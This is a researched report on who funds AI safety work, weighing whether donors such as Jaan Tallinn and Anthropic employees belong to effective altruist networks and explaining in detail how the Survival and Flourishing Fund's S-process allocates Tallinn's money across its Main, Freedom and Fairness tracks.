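# Whether AI safety donors from tech wealth and AI company shares belong to effective altruist networks

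## Effective altruism, its main AI safety funder, and how to tell whether a donor belongs

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Nonprofits that depend on donations do much of this work. For about a decade, most of those donations have come through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It developed alongside effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

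Other large donors have since begun funding AI safety, most of them rich from technology. They include Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and the cofounders and employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If these donors belong to the same social networks as the first funder, the field may have gained money without gaining an independent view of what to fund. Their membership is hard to determine because effective altruism has no membership list, and some of the people outsiders most associate with it deny belonging to it.

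### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruism (EA) began at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" came in 2011, when the two men set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella for the pledge and a careers service, 80,000 Hours. According to the Centre's *CEA press kit*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same money. If so, choosing well matters far more than giving a bit extra. Effective altruists therefore compare causes as different as malaria and factory farming by asking how large each problem is, how little others spend on it, and whether money can do much about it.

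That reasoning led to an odd mix of people. The blogger ozymandias (2025) observes in *Effective Altruism* that people usually identify the movement by pointing at three groups: those who fund rigorously tested health programmes for the global poor, those who campaign for farmed animals, and those who worry that AI will kill everyone. The balance between them has shifted. The press kit puts global health and development at more than 60% of the grant money from EA-associated organisations between 2012 and 2023. For 2025 alone, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account that draws on a public grants database, counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million under long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million under global health. The two figures cover different years and sets of funders,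 so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that EA donors and AI safety donors overlap more than they did five years ago.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its proponents usually argue that far more people may live in the future than live today, so an event that ended humanity would prevent all of those future lives as well as ending the present ones, and even a small reduction in its probability would be very valuable. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists longtermism as one strand of the movement, and both founders have written books in its favour, but the Centre for Effective Altruism stresses that many effective altruists reject it. People can also care about AI without being longtermists, since someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years can worry about them purely for the sake of people alive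 now.

The rationalist community centers on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. It is older than EA (Yudkowsky wrote most of its founding essays between 2006 and 2009), and it focuses on how to notice one's own biases, weigh evidence and change one's mind. Charity isn't central to it. Yudkowsky was also among the first to argue at length that a machine smarter than people would be hard to control, so many rationalists became concerned about AI risk without first comparing charities. The two groups share conferences, websites, employers and many members. Still, someone can be an effective altruist who spends a lifetime working on bed nets and never reads LessWrong, or a rationalist who funds AI safety but thinks EA is misguided.

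The effective altruism community is fairly small. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts about 7,200 separate attendees across its conferences and summits, and 11,400 logged-in visitors to its online forum. In a community of that size, it is unsurprising for a donor and a grantee to know each other, and that alone doesn't prove much.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and was later an early investor in Anthropic. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but most of its money still came from Moskovitz and Tuna. When it changed its name, it reported having helped the couple give away over $4 billion, and said it chose the new name partly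 because it wanted to work for other donors too (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors can now pay into its funds. They supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so roughly four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

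Coefficient Giving seems to provide somewhere between half and three quarters of philanthropic funding for AI safety. A 2026 LessWrong post puts the year's philanthropy for AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion, or three quarters, coming from Coefficient Giving. This is one author's rough guess, and the author admits to being a little picky about what counts. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that lists funders one by one, gives expected figures for 2026 that add up to nearly $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, or about 56%. The same table implies a share of around 72% for 2025. Most of the drop comes from two entries, $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. The first is a half-year figure doubled, the second is an outright estimate, and some of the listed money appears twice.

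In October 2025, a few weeks before it took its current name, Coefficient Giving published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. In the post, it concedes that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller, independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for such work in the meantime.

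The post's other reasons are more practical. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it. A policy group's standing also depends on who funds it, so a European group does better with a recognisably European donor. Many grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can make room for another from Good Ventures. The field was also small, with about a twentieth of the philanthropic funding that went to limiting climate change. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually point an outside donor to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones.

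The same post invites donors to seek advice from Coefficient Giving, which it says already advises more than twenty. A donor who accepts makes the funding less concentrated but does little about the blind spots. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes this point about Anthropic's staff in particular, even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

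### What "diversified funding" can mean

People who call for more diverse AI safety funding may want any of four things, and a new donor can provide one without the others.

The simplest benefit comes from having more donors. If three donors each provide a third of a research group's budget, none of them can close it by leaving. This would be true even if all three followed the same adviser's list.

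Increasing the number of independent judges is harder. Very few people look at an application and make up their own minds. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving in May 2026, estimates that one new hire would likely move more than $30 million in their first year. That is about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds mostly for Tallinn's money, expects to give in all of 2026. In the comments, someone who has served as an evaluator for that fund named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't supplied it. The writer replied that some groups want other funders, some fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and some are waiting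 for a member of staff to have time. The writer also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made them look like worse bets. One side may be wrong, but a grantee mistakenly rejected by one funder can still try the other.

Grantmakers who judge independently may still agree about everything, so a wider spread of views is a separate aim. Two grantmakers who never speak can have read the same books, and may both think that safety research inside or alongside the AI companies is the sensible thing to fund. A useful test is whether donors fund groups that want AI development stopped. Holly Elmore, who runs one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing it money to protect Anthropic's interests. An accusation from a disappointed applicant doesn't establish the motive, and the pattern of grants across several donors would be better evidence.

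A final question is whether the donors' fortunes rise and fall together. If ten donors hold most of their wealth in one company's shares, a fall in the share price will leave them all with less to give at the same time, even if their opinions differ. Grantees who thought they had spread their risk by taking money from several of these donors still depend on that one company's share price.

The field has gained a large new funder before. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a while the public face of effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with a plan to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, within a year. MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was among the five people who ran it, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September, though the forum's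 page puts its lifetime grants nearer $100 million. FTX collapsed in November. The fund's team resigned in an open letter warning that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised, according to a separate report by Fortune (2022). Grantees who had already received their money risked losing it, because US bankruptcy law lets a court order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes researchers wondering whether they would have to repay their grants, and whether they ought to. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action, without mentioning the Future Fund by name. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic shares that employees earned legitimately carry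 no such threat of repayment, but they can lose their value before employees donate them.

### Five questions to ask about a donor

With no register to consult, the evidence has to come from several places. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Where did the wealth come from? Company filings, share registers and reports of sales usually settle this. Moskovitz made a fortune at Facebook, outside the movement. Money from a company whose founders met through EA would be a different case.

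2. Who are the donor's friends and colleagues, and what does the donor claim to be? Public statements and pledge lists help here, as do board seats, past jobs and marriages. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, which is about as close as a tie gets. Other evidence is thinner. Transformer found nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. That does show a difference between the companies, though it reveals little about the employees who stayed at home.

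3. Who decides on the grants? A donor may choose personally, hire staff, appoint a panel or follow an adviser. Grantmakers often describe their procedures and name their evaluators, and US foundations list their officers and trustees in tax filings. What a procedure looks like on paper may not reveal whose opinion carries the most weight.

4. Who receives them? Grant databases and tax filings answer this best, with gaps. US private foundations must list their grants. A donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account where the donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends recipients later, need not reveal which donor was behind which grant. Even for Coefficient Giving, the funder bulletin had to work from published grants, because its compiler didn't know how much had gone to AI safety unannounced.

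5. What does the wealth depend on today? Share registers and stock market filings show large holdings, and past sales show how far a donor has moved into other things. Small holders, such as ordinary employees, mostly stay invisible.

### Definitions that decide the answer in advance

A wide enough definition would make every AI safety donor an effective altruist. The movement paid for so much of the field's early growth that almost everyone in the field has taken a grant from it, attended one of its conferences or hired someone who did. Jacobin argues that AI safety funding circulates within a self-selecting community. The fellowships and think tanks it refers to do exist, but its main figure groups grants by cause and doesn't show who received them. Coefficient Giving's AI grants have also gone to the computer scientist Percy Liang at Stanford, to the RAND Corporation, and to the mathematician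 Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that would draw top mathematicians into the subject. Counting these recipients as insiders because they accepted the money assumes what needs to be shown. Puel (2026) goes further in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* and finds an echo of longtermism in the name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, but a phrase in a name is very weak evidence of a tie to the movement.

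Whether donors call themselves effective altruists is too narrow a test of whether they belong, because the label has become a liability. The FTX fraud damaged it first. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, recounts that in September 2026 Trump administration officials began attacking the movement by name, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Anyone running a company now has good reason to disown the label, and can do so while keeping the same friends and making the same grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an obvious example. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps a distance from it, and Amodei has also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Coefficient Giving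 is ambivalent too. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many staff come from outside the movement, but said in the same answer that the organisation funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

Some donors who distance themselves from effective altruism have really changed their minds, and a pledge signed ten years ago is poor evidence of what its signer believes today. What a donor does afterwards is better evidence. If the grants still go to the same organisations on the advice of the same people, dropping the label has changed nothing for the field. A donor who funds work that Coefficient Giving has turned down, on the advice of people it neither employs nor advises, adds a second opinion, even if the donor still attends effective altruist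 conferences.

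## Jaan Tallinn: where his money came from and whom he worked with

Jaan Tallinn was worrying about dangerous AI before effective altruism had a name, and he made his first fortune in a business unrelated to charity. Both facts support counting him as an independent donor, but he also led the first large investment in Anthropic, with Moskovitz among the other investors, and most of his wealth is now in that company's shares.

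### From Skype to AI risk

eBay bought Skype, the internet calling service, in 2005 and sold most of it again in 2009. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates Tallinn's own sale to 2009, while other accounts put it in 2005. Either way, the money came from ordinary consumer software.

Tallinn's concern about AI seems to have come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Longterm Wiki, a reference site more useful for finding leads than as an authority, dates this influence to 2009. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn on stage for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, recalled first meeting him eight years earlier, when Tallinn had just finished with Skype and gave a talk at a Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran those conferences.

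Given these dates, effective altruism can't have introduced Tallinn to AI risk. In 2009 Giving What We Can was just starting at Oxford, and its founders were mostly concerned with global poverty. If anything, Tallinn and the movement learned about AI risk from some of the same people.

Tallinn told readers on LessWrong in 2025 that he had found his collaborators in the San Francisco Bay Area and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024. Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, also worked there.

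### The institutes he helped to found

Tallinn then helped to set up several institutes, starting with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end humanity or wreck civilisation, including AI and engineered diseases. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) names him as a co-founder, and Longterm Wiki gives the year as 2012. His partners were the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, both senior academics who had made their careers well outside effective altruism.

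The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and funds work on the dangers of powerful technology, followed in 2014, according to the same wiki. Kitson (2026), in *Skype co-founder agrees that unregulated AI could destroy humanity*, calls Tallinn a founding member. The physicist Max Tegmark was another. Since 2019, most of Tallinn's grants have gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of evaluators recommend how to divide his money.

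By the end of the 2010s, Tallinn was a central figure in AI safety but almost unknown outside it. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, had to explain to readers who Tallinn was, though he wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, including Elon Musk.

### Investing in companies he feared

Tallinn has also bought shares in companies building AI. Semafor reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He invested because he thought AI was a threat, and told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

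The argument is roughly that a startup sells a limited number of shares each time it raises money, so an investor who worries about AI can buy shares that would otherwise go to an indifferent one, and gain some access to the founders. Its weak point is the assumption that the indifferent investor was ready to buy. If nobody else would have put up the money, the worried investor has simply helped to build an AI company.

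It is hard to say which of these happened with Anthropic. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei was looking for backers in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. That May, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). The lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms, and the others join on the same basis, so the lead has more influence than the size of the investment suggests. Amodei said at the time that the company expected to concentrate on research in the near term, which would have appealed to an investor with Tallinn's worries.

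The other investors were Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, and Tallinn, the best-known alternative to him, therefore backed the same AI company in the same round. This doesn't show that either followed the other, and Schmidt's investment suggests that the deal had some appeal outside their circle. Still, two donors would be less likely to invest in the same early round if they were acting on unrelated information.

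Tallinn has since told Semafor that the strategy didn't work ("Plan A failed"), complaining of a "dissonance" in people who were concerned in private but publicly resisted any steps to address the problem. He later went further in a December 2026 BBC interview, reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, saying he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI isn't kept under human control. He said that AI capabilities are growing exponentially because AI now helps to build more AI, and that this "needs to stop". He wants a moratorium on training, while people could still use existing models. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

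A moratorium on new models would probably cost Tallinn a great deal of money, because investors presumably value Anthropic for the models it has yet to build. Some critics dismiss AI companies' calls for regulation as a way for the leading companies to protect their position, and a halt that left today's models on sale would at least let Anthropic keep its current customers. Tallinn also praised a government for blocking one of Anthropic's own products. His shares may have affected his judgement, but they haven't stopped him from supporting measures that could hurt the company.

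### How rich Anthropic has made him

The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev put Tallinn first on its 2026 rich list, with €10.3 billion. Деловые ведомости's *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции и в другие крупные* (2026) reported in September that Äripäev had counted his Anthropic stake for the first time. Two months later Anthropic listed on the stock market, and Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) gave a new estimate of €15.5 billion. Longterm Wiki still listed his wealth as about $900 million.

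Anthropic accounts for most of his assets, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, a radio discussion among the people who compile the list. They thought a fortune of €25 billion to €30 billion was realistic for 2027, and agreed that this depended almost entirely on Anthropic's share price. He has other investments with potential, but they are small by comparison.

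The source of Tallinn's wealth has changed over time. He made the money that let him co-found institutes in 2012 and 2014 from Skype, without help from effective altruism. Most of what he could give in future comes from a company whose leaders have close ties to the movement. However, he got his stake by investing his own money, rather than by earning shares as an employee whom the movement had steered towards the job.

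### What he gives

Tallinn is unusually open about his totals. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) he announced a commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024 and a web page explaining his policies as a donor. Each year he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Using the lowest price protected him from owing more than he could afford after a crash, while still letting the commitment grow if ether did well. The link to ether suggests that he expected the money to come from cryptocurrency, not from Anthropic, which didn't yet exist.

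In 2021 the formula required $14.4 million, and he made $22 million in endpoint grants, his term for money that reaches a final recipient and not just another fund, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022). For 2024 the formula required $42 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in endpoint grants, plus $2 million for administration and for software to support his philanthropy.

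That completed the pledge, but he kept giving. He made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from Tallinn, though nearly $10 million depended on the recipients finding other donors to match it. Tallinn said the matching was an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". The fund expects to give around $30 million in 2026.

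Tallinn's giving has not yet grown in line with his fortune. His 2024 grants come to about 0.3% of what he was worth at Anthropic's listing. The comparison is slightly unfair, because his Anthropic shares were worth much less in 2024 and he couldn't have sold them on a stock exchange. In 2025 a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest away, given how soon he expects powerful AI. Tallinn replied that he had none. He wrote that his timelines were uncertain and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it’s not obvious at all what to spend it on".

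That answer is surprising from someone who expects extinction within a few years. It also leaves open how much he will give. If Tallinn gave away even 5% of his estimated wealth each year, he would give roughly $900 million annually, almost as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on technical AI safety and related work in 2026.

### A rationalist donor or an effective altruist one?

There is a decent case for calling Tallinn a rationalist donor rather than an effective altruist one. Yudkowsky influenced him first, and Tallinn announces his giving on LessWrong. His money goes overwhelmingly to one cause (Longterm Wiki classifies 86% of the 2025 round as AI safety), while effective altruists have traditionally spread theirs over several.

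The last of these points has weakened, since Coefficient Giving now spends more on AI than on global health. The movement also regards Tallinn as one of its own. The introduction to the 2018 fireside chat at the Effective Altruism Global conference says that he "has been an effective altruist for many years", though the organisers wrote it and had reason to be generous with the label when introducing their own speaker. Scene Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* records that the blogger Scott Alexander, who is outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has called the fund "an EA-aligned group".

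Tallinn talks about charity much as effective altruists do. In 2022, a reader asked him about the risks of funding software that others might misuse. He answered that asking about negative side effects is "a potential expected value spoiler for pretty much all longtermist interventions", because such interventions tend to aim at results several causal steps away. This is a real reservation about longtermist giving, but it is one a longtermist would raise, in longtermist terms, while an outside sceptic would more likely have asked why anyone should fund such things at all.

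Tallinn's friends and colleagues also place him in the same social world as the effective altruists who fund AI safety, though he came to it separately and may never have called himself an effective altruist. Labenz, who interviewed him at the 2018 conference, was an evaluator for the 2025 grant round. Tallinn's Oxford colleagues worked alongside Ord, and Moskovitz, like him, invested in Anthropic.

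His different starting point has only partly affected his giving. In the 2025 round, MIRI was due to receive $1.6 million, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, $1.3 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism $117,000. That is a clear preference for rationalist institutions over the effective altruism movement's central organisation, although MIRI and Lightcone together made up less than a tenth of the round. Another $1 million was for a centre at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

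The MIRI grant is more telling because MIRI now argues that governments should halt the development of more powerful AI. Tallinn funds this advocacy and argues for a halt himself, while holding a stake worth billions in a company that a halt would stop from training its next model.

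## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: who decides where Tallinn's money goes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to help decide where Tallinn's money goes. In the 2025 round, three of the twelve recommenders accounted for 97% of MIRI's $1.6 million grant. SFF deliberately lets a few recommenders fund a project that the rest are unenthusiastic about, so many of Tallinn's grants reflect a recommender's opinion more than his own. Whether these grants add independent judgement to the field depends on who the recommenders are and how much control Tallinn has given them.

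### Why Tallinn set up a fund

Tallinn created SFF largely so that he wouldn't have to make donation decisions himself, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Mowshowitz, who writes a blog mostly about AI, has been a recommender in four SFF rounds. People known to give away millions have to wonder whether a friendly stranger is about to ask for money. If somebody else decides, they can truthfully say so and continue the conversation.

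SFF's first money came in 2019 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch had founded and Tallinn had funded. Critch also helped develop SFF's method of choosing grants. SFF gave out $2 million in its first round at the end of that year, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The annual total rose to about $19 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2023, although a separate scheme, Lightspeed Grants, organised nearly $10 million of the 2023 figure. The total fell to about $24 million in 2024, then rose to about $35 million in 2025. The announced rounds total roughly $146 million.

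Tallinn hasn't supplied all of this money. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was a second funder that year. But Tallinn was the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025.

Some grants bypass the recommenders. Since 2024, an Initiative Committee has made grants without waiting for applications. The EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* describes a sister body, under the same leadership, that makes smaller grants to individuals.

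### The S-process, step by step

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because it lets Tallinn and the recommenders simulate many ways of delegating the money.

Tallinn starts by choosing recommenders. According to Mowshowitz, in 2021 Tallinn listed people he thought would do the job well, then narrowed the list using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

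Applicants usually need a speculation grant, a smaller and quicker award from one of a separate group called speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers. An application that attracts at least $10,000 from speculators goes through to the main round. Recommenders can add others, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Speculators get their budgets refilled or increased if the recommenders later think well of their choices. This rewards them for good judgement, but also for guessing what the recommenders will like.

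For each applicant they take seriously, recommenders then estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The resulting marginal value curve normally slopes downwards, since a group's first $100,000 may keep it running while its tenth $100,000 pays for something it could do without. In 2021 recommenders set only three numbers per applicant, which were the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. Groups that asked for a lot did well, because a large request stretched the curve and made even the first $100,000 easier to get. Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that by 2024 recommenders could build a curve out of straight segments, so they could value the first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at almost nothing.

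The recommenders meet three or four times, for about three hours each, and revise their curves as they argue. In 2021 the software highlighted the applicants they disagreed about most, so that they could spend their time on those. A recommender with a conflict of interest over an applicant could answer questions about it, but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't fund that applicant.

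Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender. It shows how much he values letting that person direct one more dollar, and it determines the person's budget. Recommenders learn their budgets only at the very end, as Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), a recommender that year, explains in *SFF is very suboptimal*. In 2021 the recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least.

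The software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 of that person's budget to the applicant where that person most values an additional dollar, given what the applicant has already received from the others. It stops when the budgets run out. Since 2024, the process has also included an artificial participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which has its own budget and uses the average of the other recommenders' curves.

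Tallinn chooses the recommenders and decides how far to trust each of them. He can also change the grant amounts, and SFF's rules let him fund applicants that the process didn't endorse. He has therefore mostly given up the work of reading applications, and has kept more control than his reason for creating the fund suggests.

### How one enthusiast can secure a grant

Suppose Tallinn has $1 million and two recommenders, Ada and Ben, whom he trusts equally, so each has $500,000 to direct. A policy institute, a training programme and a group of mathematicians with an unusual theory apply for grants. Each recommender scores the value of the first dollar given to each applicant, and that score falls by one point for every $100,000 the applicant receives, until it reaches zero.

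| | Policy institute | Training programme | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's score for the first dollar | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben's score for the first dollar | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Grant if each directs $500,000 | $350,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Grant if Ada directs $800,000 and Ben $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Grant if one budget follows their average score | $375,000 | $275,000 | $350,000 |

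Ada gives her first $200,000 to the policy institute. By then her score for it has dropped to 8, the same as for the training programme, so she splits her remaining $300,000 evenly between the two. Ben gives all $500,000 to the mathematicians, because even after that he scores their next dollar at 5, and he never scores the other two above 4.

A committee that needed a majority would have turned the mathematicians down, because Ada thinks the grant is worthless. Under the S-process, they get the largest grant of the three. Averaging the scores would cut that grant to $350,000. Tallinn could cut it further, to $200,000, by trusting Ben less, without expressing any opinion about mathematics.

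Ada can't reduce the grant through her own scores, even if she thinks the mathematicians will do harm. The lowest useful score is zero, so a grant she considers dangerous counts the same as one she considers pointless. She can only try to persuade Ben or hope that Tallinn notices. For this reason, Mowshowitz suggested after the 2021 round letting recommenders enter negative numbers.

Some grants have gone through despite strong objections from recommenders. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a fertility biotechnology company, received $667,000, mostly from the Main Track, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 in 2024, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned that recommendation too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that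 its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

This is about as far as a grantmaker can get from a single house view, and Stein-Perlman, who dislikes much about how SFF operates, finds the basic idea attractive for that reason. But the benefit depends on how much the recommenders differ. If they all have the same friends and have read the same books, letting each of them follow their enthusiasms won't produce much variety.

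### What the 2025 tracks funded

SFF has tried to get more variety by adding specialised panels. Since 2024, the Main Track's six recommenders have worked alongside three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is for finding ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for finding ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. Mowshowitz, who sat on the first Freedom Track, says there was a worry that the usual process gave freedom too little weight.

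| Panel in 2025 | Planned budget | Amount directed | Largest grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (6 recommenders) | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | AI Futures Project, SecureDNA, Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Freedom (3) | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | MIRI, PIBBSS, RAND |
| Fairness (3) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | Centre for the Governance of AI, AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Synthetic mean | none announced | $3.6 million | FAR AI, Centre for the Governance of AI |

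These recommendations total about $34.3 million. The expected total is $34.9 million because some speculation grants were larger than the final recommendations.

The Main Track favoured forecasting, policy and biosecurity. It gave $1.5 million to the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, and $1.4 million to SecureDNA, which works to prevent misuse of synthetic DNA. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the whole round's biosecurity grants at about $2.5 million, most of it from the Main Track. The Freedom Track favoured unusual technical research. Besides its grant to MIRI, it gave $1 million to PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in biological and social systems, and about $700,000 to a group that studies how complex systems of AIs and people behave. The Fairness Track's grants were much smaller. The largest were $318,000 for the Centre for the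 Governance of AI, $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell University.

The difference in budgets is more revealing than the choice of grantees. SFF had planned about the same amount for Freedom and Fairness, but the Freedom recommenders directed nearly eight times as much. Each Freedom recommender directed an average of $4.7 million, compared with $2.5 million for each Main Track recommender and $600,000 for each Fairness recommender. Since budgets follow Tallinn's curves, he most likely preferred what the Freedom recommenders wanted to fund. The Fairness recommenders may also have found fewer applicants they liked, though they had plenty to choose from because recommenders could fund applicants from any track.

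The track names are also only a rough guide to what gets funded. Mowshowitz asked in 2024 how much weight to give freedom, and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. In 2025, $18.9 million, more than half of the money, went to applications that had claimed no connection with either theme.

### Whether the tracks chose different organisations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes a table that breaks each grant down by track, which is the best evidence that the tracks widen SFF's judgement. That year the Fairness Track directed $2.26 million, and 93% of it went to organisations that received nothing from the Main Track. They included Brown University's AI Governance Lab, Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley and a laboratory at the University of Rhode Island, none of which is a typical recipient of AI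 safety money.

Most of these groups also had no speculation grant, and organisations without one received about 83% of the Fairness money, according to the same table. They would probably not have got in through SFF's usual route, so the Fairness recommenders seem to have brought in applicants whom the existing network had missed or rejected.

The effect was weaker in 2025. Total recommendations grew by about 80%, but the Fairness Track's share fell from 12% to 5%, and the share of its money going to recipients the Main Track didn't fund fell to 68%. Its largest grant that year went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, an established AI safety organisation that funders could easily have found without a special panel.

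The Freedom Track is harder to interpret. In 2024, 55% of its money went to organisations that got nothing from the Main Track, compared with 19% in 2025. The 2025 figure may overstate how much the two tracks agreed, because many of the Main Track's contributions that year were tiny. The Main Track gave PIBBSS $12,000, for example, while the Freedom Track gave it $1 million. Including organisations that got less than a tenth as much from the Main Track as from the Freedom Track raises the 2025 figure to 61%.

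Even this can't separate disagreement from timing, because the software counts money an applicant has already received. A Main Track recommender may like a group and still give it nothing because someone on another track funded it first. The recommenders also anticipate one another's choices. Mowshowitz gave low priority to training programmes and to organisations that pass money on to others, partly because he expected other people to fund them, and they did. In 2024 the Main Track alone gave $639,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and $522,000 to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. In 2025 only the Main Track funded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

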